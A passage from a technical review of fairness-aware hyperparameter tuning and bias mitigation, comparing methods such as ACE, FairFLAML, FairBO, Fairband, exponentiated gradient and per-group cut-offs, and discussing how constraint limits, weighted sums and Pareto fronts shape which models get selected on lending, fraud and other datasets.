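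A search can also fail to find any feasible model. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tuned a small language model to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They limited the average failure rate, meaning how often small changes to a sentence altered the model's answer, to 0.19, 0.20, 0.24 or 0.25. ACE found a feasible model in all three runs at every limit. ASHA and tuning without early stopping found one in all three runs only at 0.25. Someone who saw only the failed runs might conclude that the limit was impossible to meet.

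The same experiment shows a weakness of ACE. At the loosest limit, the best feasible models had poor accuracy early in training, and ACE stopped them. Tuning without early stopping performed about as well as ACE at this limit.

A lender that sees a large loss of accuracy under a tight limit therefore has reason to search longer or use a better method before deciding that fairness reduces accuracy too much. If a second search recovers most of the loss, the limit did not cause that part of it.

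### A disparity built into the data

The gap that ACE had to limit was probably at least partly artificial. Chen and colleagues prepared the data by following Fairlearn, whose teaching example on this dataset adds a disparity between men and women. The example imitates a real case described by Microsoft (2020), in which a model trained on loan applications treated men and women unequally, although sex was not one of its inputs. Fairlearn's mitigation methods reduced that disparity from 8 percentage points to 1. The loan data are not public, so the teaching example alters the Taiwanese data instead.

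A tutorial on the website of Weights & Biases, which makes experiment-tracking tools, includes code adapted from the older version of this example. The code replaces each client's credit limit with an invented number. For women, this number is the outcome to be predicted (1 for default, 0 for payment) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, while for men it is only noise. A second Weights & Biases tutorial, *Fairness*, describes the same replacement.

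A rule that used only this feature, predicting default whenever its value is above 0.5, would catch 95% of the women who default but only 5% of the men who default, a gap of 0.90 in true positive rates. It would wrongly flag 5% of the women and 5% of the men who pay. A full model has a smaller gap because it also uses payment histories, which help predict default for men too. To reduce the gap further, a tuner has to find models that rely less on the invented feature or use the other features better.

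Chen and colleagues do not mention an invented feature, so it is an inference that they used this version. They report 22 features. According to Fairlearn's documentation, the original dataset has 23, so removing sex leaves 22. Replacing the credit limit does not change that number, so the count fits both this version and the original data with only sex removed.

The current version of the example, Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions*, adds a different feature, an invented interest rate that averages 0 for people who pay and 2 for people who default. Its standard deviation is 1 for men and 2 for women, so the feature now predicts better for men. A rule that predicts default above 1 would have a true positive rate of 0.84 for men and 0.69 for women, and a false positive rate of 0.16 for men and 0.31 for women. Both gaps are 0.15, which would meet even the hard limit of 0.25, while the older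 feature on its own exceeds the easy limit several times over.

How hard it is to meet a limit of 0.25 on this dataset therefore depends largely on which invented feature someone added. This does not undermine the comparison between search methods, since all of them used the same data. But the 0.36-point drop does not show how large the drop would be if real credit decisions treated groups equally. If the 8-point disparity in Microsoft's case is comparable to EOD, that lender met the hard limit before any mitigation.

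### AUC and the cut-off

EOD depends on the cut-off but AUC does not, so a tuner can meet an EOD limit in ways that make the decisions worse without changing AUC.

Suppose a model estimates each client's probability of default and predicts default above 0.5. Halving every probability keeps the clients in the same order, so the AUC stays the same. No probability is now above 0.5, so the model predicts that nobody will default, and its EOD is 0. Judged by AUC and EOD, the model looks as good as before and perfectly fair, although it no longer identifies any defaulters.

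Hyperparameters can have a similar effect. LightGBM normally starts every client's score at the overall default rate, here about 22%, and each tree moves the scores up or down by an amount that depends on the learning rate. The search space in the ACE experiment allowed as few as four trees and a learning rate as low as 1/1024. With those settings, every score stays close to 0.22, so no client reaches a cut-off of 0.5, but the small differences between scores still rank the clients. More trees would improve the ranking but could still leave the scores below the cut-off.

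Chen and colleagues do not report the cut-off or the selected models' error rates, so it is unclear whether their search took advantage of this. That makes ACE's small drop of 0.36 points harder to interpret, because the accuracy of the actual decisions may have fallen by more.

Ordinary accuracy would give only limited protection, because about 78% of the clients did not default and a model that predicts payment for everyone is therefore right about 78% of the time. Fairlearn's example instead uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of defaulters and the share of payers classified correctly. The same model scores only 50% on that measure. A lender that prefers AUC can also require a minimum true positive rate, or choose the cut-off before computing EOD and report the resulting decisions.

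### Feasible share as a measure of difficulty

Both limits in the ACE experiment are loose compared with the 0.05 used to test FairBO. An EOD of 0.25 would allow a lender to refuse 5% of the women who would repay and 30% of the men who would repay. If the decline continued at the same rate, tightening the limit from 0.25 to 0.05 would lower AUC by about one more point. That estimate might be too low, because in theory each further tightening reduces the best possible classifier's accuracy by at least as much as the last. But AUC need not follow the same pattern.

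One way to measure a limit's difficulty is the feasible share, the proportion of configurations in the search space that satisfy the limit. Ran, Brulin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Evaluation Planning for Heterogeneous Optimization*, used it to create easy and hard versions of two standard test problems, a mathematical problem called TNK and the design of a welded beam.

Ran and colleagues spread 30,000 sample designs across each search space, then loosened or tightened all the constraints together until the feasible share was near a target. The feasible share was 25% for TNK and 36% for the beam in the easy versions, and 1.1% and 0.11% in the hard versions. They chose such low values for the hard versions because shares of 3% to 5% had not made feasible designs difficult enough to find.

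Chen and colleagues do not report the feasible share at either limit. The random search without early stopping, which completed 37 trials in an hour, gives a rough indication of it.

| Feasible share | Expected feasible trials among 37 | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 2 | 15% |
| 1% | 0.4 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 96% |

The reported average under the hard limit implies that all three runs found a feasible model. If the feasible share were below 1.2%, this would happen less than 5% of the time. The hard limit was therefore probably easier to meet than those in the hard versions of TNK and the beam.

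The feasible share also explains why random search does worse under a tighter limit even when it still finds feasible configurations. The best of n random trials is, on average, in the top 1/(n + 1) of the configurations sampled from. With 37 feasible trials, that is the top 3% of feasible configurations. If only a tenth of configurations are feasible, the search has about four candidates, and the best of them is on average in the top 20%. Random search would need about 370 trials to reach the top 3% again. So the measured score would drop even if the tighter limit excluded none of the best models.

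Two limits with the same feasible share can raise the lowest achievable loss by different amounts. Watanabe and Hutter give an example with two hyperparameters, x and y, in which the loss is x² + y² and the feasible configurations form a circle of radius 1.73. When the circle is centred at (0.5, 0.5), it contains the point with the lowest loss, 0, so the limit does not raise the minimum. When it is centred at (2.3, 2.3), it lies away from the good configurations, and the lowest feasible loss is about 2.3. In fairness tuning, a large feasible share is therefore of little use if most of the feasible models are close to constant.

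*GNBG-C* (2026) describes a generator of test problems for constrained optimization. The user can control both the share of the search space that is feasible and whether the best solution lies strictly inside the feasible region or on its boundary. These two settings can conflict, because a boundary that has to pass through the best solution cannot move freely to enlarge the feasible region.

A lender can estimate both properties from a first batch of random trials by counting how many meet the limit and how many of those have competitive scores. If 10 of 100 trials meet the limit, the estimated share is 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. This adds little computation, because the tuner can use those trials as the start of its search.

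Difficulty also affects how much effort a search should spend on checking constraints. When Ran and colleagues made their problems harder, both planning methods they examined spent more of their early budget on constraints. One method followed fixed rules. For designs that looked feasible or nearly feasible, it computed a constraint exactly only when the predicted value was within half a standard deviation of the limit. The other method asked a large language model which quantities to compute, and it ranked slightly better on average across the easy and hard versions. These were engineering problems, with no model training to stop early. A lender that tried the fixed rule on EOD would probably want a wider band, because a model predicted to be half a standard deviation inside the limit still has about a 31% chance of breaking it.

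## Experiments that add bias mitigation when tuning is not enough

Under a tight limit, tuning can fail because ordinary training may not produce a model that is both accurate and fair enough. Wu and Wang (2021), in *FairAutoML*, found such a case in the Bank dataset, where the task is to predict which clients will open a term deposit. They tuned XGBoost for four hours, and none of the trained models had a demographic parity difference of 0.01 or less. When the tuner could choose among seven kinds of model, some models met that limit but predicted very badly.

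In a second four-hour search, Wu and Wang trained each configuration twice, once normally and once with a bias mitigation method. This search easily found models that met the 0.01 equalized odds limit with a decent loss. A constant model would also have met the limit but been useless to the bank. In both searches, the tuner picked configurations without using fairness, so a tuner that applied the limit might have found better models without mitigation.

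### Retraining with different weights

The mitigation method in that search was exponentiated gradient. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, designed it to work with any kind of model that can give some training cases more weight than others. For equalized odds, it works as follows:

1. Train a model on the weighted cases.
2. Measure how far each group's true and false positive rates are from the overall rates.
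3. Raise the penalty on each limit that the model breaks, and lower the penalties on the others.
4. Turn the penalties into new case weights and train again.
5. Stop when changing the models or the penalties would gain almost nothing. Keep all the trained models, and pick one at random for each decision.

Suppose all repayers make up 50% of the training data, and repayers in group b make up 10%. Group b's true positive rate is too far below the overall rate, and the penalty on that limit is λ. The new weights are

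- repayer in group b: 1 + λ(1/0.10 − 1/0.50) = 1 + 8λ
- repayer in the other group: 1 − λ/0.50 = 1 − 2λ

With λ = 0.1, the weights are 1.8 and 0.8, so training the next model puts more weight on approving repayers in group b. If λ exceeds 0.5, the second weight turns negative, and the method trains the model to reject the repayers with that weight.

The user's bound limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of fact sheets on mitigation methods, points out that the gap between two groups can therefore be up to twice the bound. It can be that large when the groups have equal numbers of repayers. In the example, the gap can be only 1.25 times the bound, because group b contains a fifth of the repayers and the overall rate stays close to the other group's rate.

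A lender can use the finished model without knowing an applicant's group. But two identical applicants can get different answers, which the Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* lists as a drawback. Storing every trained model also takes a lot of memory, and *FIFA* (2022) recommends a grid-search version for large models. This version tries a fixed set of penalties and keeps the one model with the best trade-off, so the same applicant always gets the same answer.

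### Separate cut-offs for each group

Fairlearn includes a post-processing tool called ThresholdOptimizer and illustrates it with a model that predicts which hospital patients will return. To give women and men the same true positive rate, the tool flags women who score above 0.110 and men who score above 0.104. It also has a 0.37 probability of flagging a woman who scores between 0.096 and 0.110.

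Equalized odds requires more randomness when one group's ROC curve lies above another's. In Fairlearn's example with racial groups, the tool ignores the score in 44.5% of decisions about Asian patients, 31.1% for Hispanic patients and 7.1% for Caucasian patients. In those cases it flags patients at random with probability 0.511. An Asian patient therefore has a 78% chance of being flagged with a high score (0.555 + 0.445 × 0.511) and a 23% chance with a low score.

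A looser limit would need less randomness, but ThresholdOptimizer always aims for exact equality on equalized odds. Fairlearn 0.13.0 added a tolerance setting, but only for other fairness measures. A lender that wants an EOD of at most 0.05 can instead use error-parity, the software that Cruz and Hardt released with their linear program.

### When to spend time on mitigation

Wu and Wang built mitigation into the tuning library FLAML and called the result FairFLAML. A trial with exponentiated gradient can cost 10 to 100 times as much as an ordinary one, so the tuner has to use it sparingly. Before each trial, it considers the most accurate ordinary model that breaks the limit. It mitigates that model only if two conditions hold:

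- Mitigation is likely to improve the best fair loss at a lower cost than further tuning.
- The model's projected loss after mitigation is below the best fair loss so far.

Otherwise it trains a new configuration in the ordinary way.

For the first condition, the tuner estimates how much computing time each option needs for its next improvement. It takes the largest of three numbers:

- the time spent on that option since its last improvement
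- the time between its last two improvements
- twice the amount by which its best fair loss trails the overall best, divided by the speed at which it has been improving.

Suppose the third number is small for both options. Tuning has used 200 seconds since its last improvement, so its estimate is at least 200. Mitigation has used 50 seconds since its last improvement, and its last two improvements were 120 seconds apart, so its estimate is 120 and the tuner chooses mitigation. If that trial takes 180 seconds and fails, the estimate for mitigation rises to 230 and the tuner goes back to tuning. The rule can recover from a bad estimate because each failure raises the estimate for the option that failed.

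For the second condition, the tuner adds the average loss increase from past mitigations to the candidate's current loss. If the candidate's loss is 0.090 and mitigation has added 0.006 on average, the projected loss is 0.096. Mitigation is worth trying if the best fair loss so far is 0.100, but not if it is 0.094. The tuner uses a more optimistic projection when further tuning looks slower than mitigation or when too little time remains for both.

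The expected time for mitigation also includes failed attempts. If an ordinary trial takes 5 seconds, a trial with mitigation takes 50 times as long, and 80% of mitigated models meet the limit, one success should take about 5 × 50/0.8 = 313 seconds.

### Results at 0.05 and 0.01

Wu and Wang tested FairFLAML on Adult, Bank, COMPAS and MEPS, a US survey of medical spending. They limited either demographic parity difference or EOD to 0.05 ("mild") or 0.01 ("harsh"). They ran each search on one processor core for up to an hour and repeated it with ten random seeds. They compared FairFLAML with ordinary FLAML and, when tuning only XGBoost, also with FairBO, Perrone and colleagues' constrained Bayesian optimizer.

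FairFLAML usually found a better fair loss than FLAML, and its advantage was largest at the 0.01 fairness threshold. On MEPS, tuning XGBoost with FLAML did nearly as well as FairFLAML at a threshold of 0.05, but at 0.01 it sometimes produced very poor models, and some searches found no feasible model. On COMPAS, ordinary tuning matched FairFLAML when the tuner could choose among several kinds of model.

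Mitigation may add little where tuning does find a decent feasible model. In the one run per dataset that Wu and Wang plot in more detail, FLAML's fair loss was the same as FairFLAML's on MEPS and worse by 0.1 percentage points on Bank, 0.4 on Adult and 1.6 on COMPAS. In these experiments, mitigation helped mainly by making a complete failure under the harsh limit less likely.

They also tried two other approaches, mitigating every configuration and letting the tuner switch mitigation on or off as a hyperparameter. Both did worse than FairFLAML in five-minute searches because they spent most of the search time on mitigated models that did not improve the best fair loss. Another variant spent half its time on tuning and half on mitigating the best results, and it needed a large budget to work well. Of the mitigation methods tested, exponentiated gradient worked best overall, ahead of its grid-search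 version and separate cut-offs.

Wu and Wang measured all of this on validation data, which makes the results at 0.01 hard to interpret. With 200 people in each cell of the smaller group, as in the earlier calculation, even a perfectly equal model would usually fail an EOD limit of 0.01. The problem is probably worst on COMPAS, which had only 5,278 records in their experiments.

### Is tuning alone enough?

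FairBO did much worse than both FairFLAML and ordinary FLAML in these tests, although Perrone and colleagues had found that it beat ordinary tuning and several mitigation methods. Wu and Wang explain that FairBO changes only ordinary hyperparameters, so it cannot find a good fair model if no setting of them produces one. They add that FairBO does not account for how long each configuration takes to train, so it can waste an hour on a few slow models.

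Ordinary FLAML also tunes only hyperparameters, so only the training-time explanation can account for FairBO doing worse than FLAML. That explanation also fits how the two teams ran their experiments. Perrone and colleagues gave every method 100 trials, however long they took, while Wu and Wang gave every method the same amount of time. FairBO can therefore need fewer trials than an ordinary tuner and still do worse than one that favours models that train quickly.

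The teams also used different limits. Perrone and colleagues tested 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, but not 0.01, where Wu and Wang found the clearest need for mitigation. Even at 0.10, a method that constrains training beat FairBO by one to two percentage points. The two sets of results are compatible if tuning is often good enough under moderate limits but unreliable under very tight ones.

*Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (Nguyen, Biswas and Rajan, 2023) reports stronger results for tuning. Its tuner, which minimizes a weighted sum of bias and error, repaired 60 of 64 cases of unfairness, while the existing mitigation methods tested each repaired at most 44. A case counted as repaired if the new model offered a better trade-off than replacing some of the original model's predictions with other labels, even if it did not meet a fixed fairness limit. The search could also include steps that alter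 the training data, so the experiments did not test hyperparameter tuning alone.

### Adjusting the most accurate model

Cruz and Hardt offer a simpler alternative, called post-processing: find the most accurate model without regard to fairness, then give each group its own cut-offs. They argue that earlier comparisons underrated this approach because researchers often compared post-processing at exact equality with methods that allowed a small gap, and because they started the methods from models of different quality.

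Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 0.82 and an EOD of 0.30, while a model trained with a fairness constraint has an accuracy of 0.79 and an EOD of 0.05. Neither is better on both measures. Cruz and Hardt compare such models by "unprocessing" the constrained one, which means keeping its predicted scores but choosing new cut-offs for each group to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. If the constrained model's accuracy then rises only to 0.81, the ordinary model probably has better predicted scores, and adjusting its cut-offs to reach an EOD of 0.05 should give an accuracy above 0.79.

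They tested this on MEPS and on five prediction tasks from US census surveys, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each. For each task they trained 1,000 models, with 50 random configurations for each of 20 combinations of model type and fairness method. They unprocessed all the models on validation data and chose the most accurate one. They then adjusted its cut-offs to meet a range of EOD limits, in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with the 1,000 original models on separate test data.

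The adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every limit, allowing for sampling error. The 1,000 models included 200 that Cruz and Hardt trained without any fairness method, so the result also holds against random search over ordinary hyperparameters. Post-processing was also much faster, since solving the linear program usually took a few seconds, while exponentiated gradient and its grid-search version took 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary training. FairFLAML's rule for limiting how often it applies mitigation matters much less when mitigation is so fast.

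On three of the five census tasks, however, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Such methods may therefore still be useful in training, since some of them produced slightly better scores, though perhaps only because they used more computation. The experiment shows that a lender can choose the fairness limit after training by moving the cut-offs.

The need for mitigation also depends on the data. When Cruz and Hardt compared four racial groups on the census income task, the most accurate model's EOD was 0.38. With only the two largest groups, it was 0.16. On two other census tasks with two groups, it was below 0.01, so even Wu and Wang's harsh limit would have required no mitigation.

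Other experiments on separate cut-offs and rival methods give mixed results:

- *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports an accuracy of 80.3% for post-processing on Adult and 83.3% for a penalty during training, with similar gaps in error rates. The post-processed model also had a much lower AUC, 84.4 against 90.2. The two methods may have started from scores of different quality, which is one of the flaws that unprocessing corrects.
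- *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested models trained on synthetic data with privacy protection. Post-processing was the most reliable kind of mitigation, though one of the three versions gave erratic results.
- *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) found that exponentiated gradient gave better trade-offs than its own method of altering the data. Cruz and Hardt also found that methods that alter the data did poorly.

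Combining bias mitigation methods may not help. Zhang and colleagues trained models with a fairness penalty until the equalized odds gap fell to a set level between 0.10 and 0.20, then post-processed them. The results were usually between those of the two methods used separately.

### Group membership at the time of decision

A lender can follow Cruz and Hardt's advice only if it knows each applicant's group and is allowed to use that information in the decision. Fairlearn warns that separate cut-offs for each group could count as disparate treatment in the United States or direct discrimination in the European Union. A looser limit does not remove this problem, because the cut-offs still depend on the applicant's group.

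A lender that cannot use group membership in decisions can still use ordinary tuning and exponentiated gradient, which need group membership only during development. It could also train a second model to correct the first model's scores, as Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*. Their correction used the applicant's features instead of separate cut-offs for each group. On Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, its trade-off between fairness and accuracy was about as good as that of adversarial debiasing.

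Cruz and Hardt's result also depends on accurate scores. Hardt and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, guarantees good results only when the scores are close to the true probabilities, and researchers have constructed cases in which post-processing does badly. Cruz and Hardt saw no such case in their data, but they did not test images or text. Their estimates for MEPS, by far their smallest dataset, were also much less certain.

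### Post-processing in eight domains

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied ThresholdOptimizer to untuned models in eight evaluations. These covered criminal justice, income, law school, consumer and agricultural lending, health care, education and a benchmark collection. Two used the same law school data, so there were seven independent sources. Equalized odds adjustment reduced EOD in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and evaluation and increased it in the other 6.

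Adjustment worked best where the gap was large. It reduced EOD in 12 of the 14 combinations that started above 0.2, but in only 3 of the other 7. With gradient boosting, EOD fell from 0.528 to 0.007 on the law school data but rose from 0.073 to 0.177 on agricultural loans.

Counting the combinations within each limit shows how far the adjustment fell short of the exact equality that it aimed for:

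| EOD limit | Within the limit before adjustment | Within the limit after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| 0.05 | 3 of 21 | 7 of 21 |
| 0.10 | 7 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
| 0.25 | 8 of 21 | 14 of 21 |

The shortfall arose partly because Narla chose the cut-offs on the same records that had trained the models. Random forests fit their training records almost perfectly, so their scores on those records are a poor guide to their scores for new people. Three of the six increases in EOD occurred with random forests. In a separate check on demographic parity, Narla chose the cut-offs on held-out records instead. The random forest's gap in the education data then fell from 0.235 to 0.007, whereas the original procedure had raised it to 0.363.

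Very small groups also distorted the results. The COMPAS test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and EOD compares the most extreme groups however small they are. Gradient boosting had an EOD of 1.000 on COMPAS before adjustment, but 0.296 when Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people.

A change of objective may explain some of the harm in lending. The original models used the standard cut-off, while ThresholdOptimizer chose cut-offs that maximized balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and payers equal weight. Before adjustment, gradient boosting predicted default for only about 2% of agricultural borrowers, which tends to keep EOD small. Under the demographic parity constraint, that share rose to between 16% and 19%, although only 5% of the borrowers defaulted. If equalized odds adjustment raised the share similarly, a larger EOD became possible. Narla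 did not test balanced accuracy without a fairness constraint, so the results do not separate the effect of the new objective from that of the constraint.

These results do not contradict those of Cruz and Hardt, who chose cut-offs on held-out data, had far more people in each group and used the same accuracy objective throughout. Narla's study shows what can happen when a developer uses the tool in its standard form on smaller datasets.

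Narla also found that identical runs gave different results, even with the same random seed for training. ThresholdOptimizer makes random choices when it predicts, controlled by a separate seed. Setting that seed as well made the results reproducible.

The random draws also add error to a measured gap. In Fairlearn's hospital example, the tool flags Asian patients with a probability of either 78% or 23%, apart from a few with scores between the two cut-offs. For 100 such patients who returned to hospital, the draws alone give the measured true positive rate a standard error of about 0.04. A developer can avoid this error by calculating the gap from each patient's probability of being flagged.

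## Experiments comparing a fixed threshold with weighting and trade-off curves

Most of the searches described so far used a fairness limit set in advance. Developers can also give fairness a weight in the score, or decide after seeing how much accuracy is lost at each level of fairness. These methods can select different models from the same pool.

### Other rules for choosing a model

A weighted sum combines the two measures into one score, and the tuner keeps the model with the highest:

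score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × (1 − EOD).

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much accuracy counts.

A second approach looks for the Pareto front. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one, and the front consists of the models that no other model dominates. All five models in the first section's pool are on its front, because each gain in accuracy comes with a larger EOD. For every fairness threshold, the front includes a most accurate feasible model, because any model that dominated it would also be feasible and the lender would prefer it. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, call the threshold rule the ε-constraint method and treat it, like the weighted sum, as a way of turning several objectives into one.

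With a shortlist, the developer picks the fairest model among those whose accuracy is close to the highest. This rule comes from Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, which also introduced FERM, the method that beat FairBO in the earlier comparison. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) similarly takes the fairest model with at least 95% of an ordinary model's accuracy. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) adds an upper bound on accuracy, so all the candidates have similar accuracy. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) notes that the field has no standard way to select models on both accuracy and fairness.

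Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, ranked models twice, once by loss and once by their largest violation of any limit. They chose the model whose worse rank was best, breaking ties by loss. This ensures that no other model in the pool has both a lower loss and a smaller violation. They had tried several such rules and found none perfect.

### One pool under each rule

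Four hypothetical models show how the rules differ:

| Model | Accuracy | EOD |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Q | 0.835 | 0.15 |
| R | 0.82 | 0.051 |
| S | 0.77 | 0.05 |

| Rule | Setting | Selected model |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | τ = 0.15 | Q |
| Threshold | τ = 0.05 | S |
| Weighted sum | α = 0.9 | P |
| Weighted sum | α = 0.5 | R |
| Shortlist | At least 95% of the best accuracy | Q |
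| Shortlist | At least 90% of the best accuracy | R |
| Best worst rank | Limit of 0.05 | Q |

No weight selects Q. It beats P only if α is below 0.74, and it beats R only if α is above 0.87. Yet Q is on the Pareto front, and a lender with a limit of 0.15 would want it. Karl and colleagues state the general result: a weighted sum can reach every model on a convex front, but none on the parts of a front that bend inward. (The five-model pool has no such part, so some weight selects each of its models.)

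Missing Q matters only if the lender needs a single model, because sending a random 51% of applicants to R and the rest to P would give an expected accuracy of 0.8445 and an EOD of at most 0.149, both better than Q's. A lender that wants to avoid random decisions can use another formula, the weighted Tchebycheff rule. It measures how far each model falls short of the best value in the pool on each measure, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and selects the model whose larger product is smallest. With weights of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on EOD, the rule selects Q, whose larger product is 0.030, compared with 0.035 for R, 0.060 for P and 0.070 for S.

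The threshold rule has a different weakness. At τ = 0.05 it selects S over R, losing five points of accuracy, because R's EOD is 0.001 over the limit. That difference is far below the sampling error calculated earlier, so the data cannot show that S is fairer. A weighted sum would prefer S only if accuracy had less than 2% of the weight. A shortlist can make the same bad exchange if it includes models with as little as 88% of the best accuracy, because S then qualifies and is selected for an EOD 0.001 lower than R's.

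The ranking rule does not account for the size of differences. It selects Q under a limit of 0.05, although Q's EOD is three times the limit, because Q and R tie on their worse rank and Q is more accurate. Its choice can also change when the tuner adds a model that nobody would choose. Suppose the new model has an accuracy of 0.81 and an EOD of 0.10. R is better on both measures, but with the new model included, Q drops to fourth on violations and the rule selects R.

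### FairBO against searches for the whole front

Perrone and colleagues compared FairBO, which uses constrained expected improvement, with two tuners that search for the whole trade-off curve. The first, ParEGO, repeatedly combines the objectives into a single score, using different weights each time. The second is a related method from the Dragonfly software library. All three tuned random forests on the Adult dataset with the same number of trials.

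FairBO found better models than the other two methods within the limit, a demographic parity difference of 0.05. The other two found a better trade-off curve overall, but they spent many of their trials on models that broke the limit. If a tuner spread 100 trials evenly over differences from 0 to 0.30, only about 17 would fall below 0.05.

Hypervolume, the usual score for a front, can hide this difference. It measures the area of outcomes that the models on the front match or beat, up to some reference point. Suppose one search finds a single model with an error of 0.18 and a gap of 0.05. Another finds two models, one with an error of 0.14 and a gap of 0.30, the other with an error of 0.20 and a gap of 0.05. With the reference point at an error and a gap of 1, the first search has a hypervolume of 0.779 and the second 0.802. But a lender with a limit of 0.05 should prefer the first search,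 because its model is two percentage points more accurate than the only model from the second search that meets the limit.

The evidence is thin, since Perrone and colleagues report the comparison as a plot for one kind of model on one dataset. Still, the result makes sense, and the advantage should shrink under looser limits, which more of the Pareto front satisfies.

### Weighted sums on bank-account fraud

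Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, tested weighted sums on more than 500,000 applications to open bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent. They measured performance as recall, the share of fraudulent applications that the model catches while rejecting at most 5% of legitimate ones. They measured fairness as the lowest false positive rate (the share of legitimate applicants rejected) of any age group divided by the highest, so 100% means equal rates.

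They adapted three ordinary tuners to maximize a weighted sum of the two measures. Fair Random Search and Fair TPE gave both measures equal weight. (c-TPE, described earlier, adapts TPE to handle limits.) Fairband extends Hyperband, which runs successive halving several times from different starting points. These range from 81 configurations trained on about 1% of the data to 5 trained on all of it. *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) had introduced Fairband with an example from Adult, in which a model with 0.8% lower accuracy than the best one had 44.8% higher fairness.

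One version of Fairband, FB-auto, sets the weight itself:

α = 0.5 × (average fairness − average performance) + 0.5.

If the models trained in a round average 0.3 on fairness and 0.5 on recall, α is 0.4 and the search gives fairness more weight. Every tuner had enough computation to train 24 models on the full data. The table gives average results on test data over 15 runs.

| Tuner | Fraud recall | Fairness ratio |
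|---|---|---|
| Hyperband | 68.4% | 35.2% |
| Fairband, FB-auto | 64.0% | 74.2% |
| Fairband, α = 0.5 | 52.6% | 81.3% |
| Random search | 68.1% | 45.0% |
| Fair Random Search | 62.6% | 68.6% |
| TPE | 68.5% | 33.7% |
| Fair TPE | 59.2% | 80.0% |

The headline result, 111% higher mean fairness with 6% lower performance, compares FB-auto with Hyperband on this dataset alone. Both figures are relative changes. The fairness ratio rose by 39 percentage points from a low base of 35.2%, and recall fell by 4.4 points from 68.4%. Cruz and colleagues estimate that FB-auto's models would approve 411 more legitimate older applicants a month. Relative to Hyperband, Fair TPE raised fairness by 137% and lowered performance by 14%, while Fairband with equal weights raised fairness by 131% and lowered performance by 23%. The two versions of Fairband differ only in how they set α, so the choice of weight accounts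 for the 11-point difference in their recall.

A ratio can change a lot while the difference between groups stays small. Suppose two age groups have equally many legitimate applicants, and the overall false positive rate is 5%. At Hyperband's ratio, the groups' rates would be about 7.4% and 2.6%, a gap of 0.048. At FB-auto's, they would be about 5.7% and 4.3%, a gap of 0.015. Both models would meet a limit of 0.05 on this gap, although Hyperband's would reject legitimate applicants from one group almost three times as often as from the other. If the group with the higher rate were smaller, Hyperband's gap would be larger. The study did not limit the gap in true positive rates, so its results do not translate into EOD.

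The results were similar on three public datasets, where the performance measure was precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Compared with Hyperband, FB-auto raised test fairness by 147% on Donors Choose (predicting which school projects will miss their funding), 68% on Adult and 76% on COMPAS, and lowered precision by 5% to 7%. Fairness was sometimes much lower on the test data than on the validation data. FB-auto's fairness on Donors Choose fell from 98.2% to 86.5%, and equal-weight Fairband's on COMPAS fell from 95.5% to 80.7%.

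These experiments show that a tuner can find much fairer models when fairness is part of its objective. They do not show that a weighted sum is better than a threshold, because the ordinary tuners did not use fairness either to search or to choose the final model. Cruz and colleagues object that a constrained tuner targets a single trade-off, which may be infeasible, and leaves the user unaware of the others. They justify the weighted sum by noting that the fronts they plotted, from 10,000 configurations per dataset, were mostly convex. This supports using a weighted sum with large pools, but a short search produces far fewer models, and their front can easily bend inward as it does at Q.

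### A weighted sum over whole pipelines

In *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, Simões and Correia (2026) used a weighted sum to choose the whole pipeline, including which rows and columns of the data to train on. They searched with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, running it 150 times on each of three datasets for 30 minutes per run. They compared the results with searches that considered only performance.

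With α = 0.8, performance had 80% of the weight, split equally between the true positive rate and a correlation between predictions and outcomes. Fairness had the other 20%, split equally among demographic parity difference, EOD and a measure based on the groups' ROC curves. The true positive rate therefore had a weight of 0.4 and EOD had a weight of 0.067, so a one-point fall in the true positive rate cancelled a six-point improvement in EOD if the other measures stayed the same. Few users would notice this trade-off from the value of α.

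Simões and Correia report that average fairness improved by 14.5% and predictive performance fell by 9.4%, while the pipelines used 35.7% less data. They describe these figures as averages of the percentage changes in all the measures. But the nine fairness changes they list average 10.5%, and the twelve performance changes average 11.5%. By these averages, the relative loss in performance was slightly larger than the gain in fairness.

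The results for EOD alone varied widely:

| Dataset | EOD, performance only | EOD, weighted sum | True positive rate, performance only | True positive rate, weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Credit card | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Bank marketing | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

All of these averages are far above even the easy limit of 0.325. One reason is that Simões and Correia compared every combination of protected categories on Adult, such as age, race and sex together. Some combinations contain very few people, and EOD depends on the most extreme groups. A weighted sum always returns a model, even a very unfair one. A constrained tuner might have found no feasible model except a nearly constant one, and the user would then have known to reconsider the limit and the groups.

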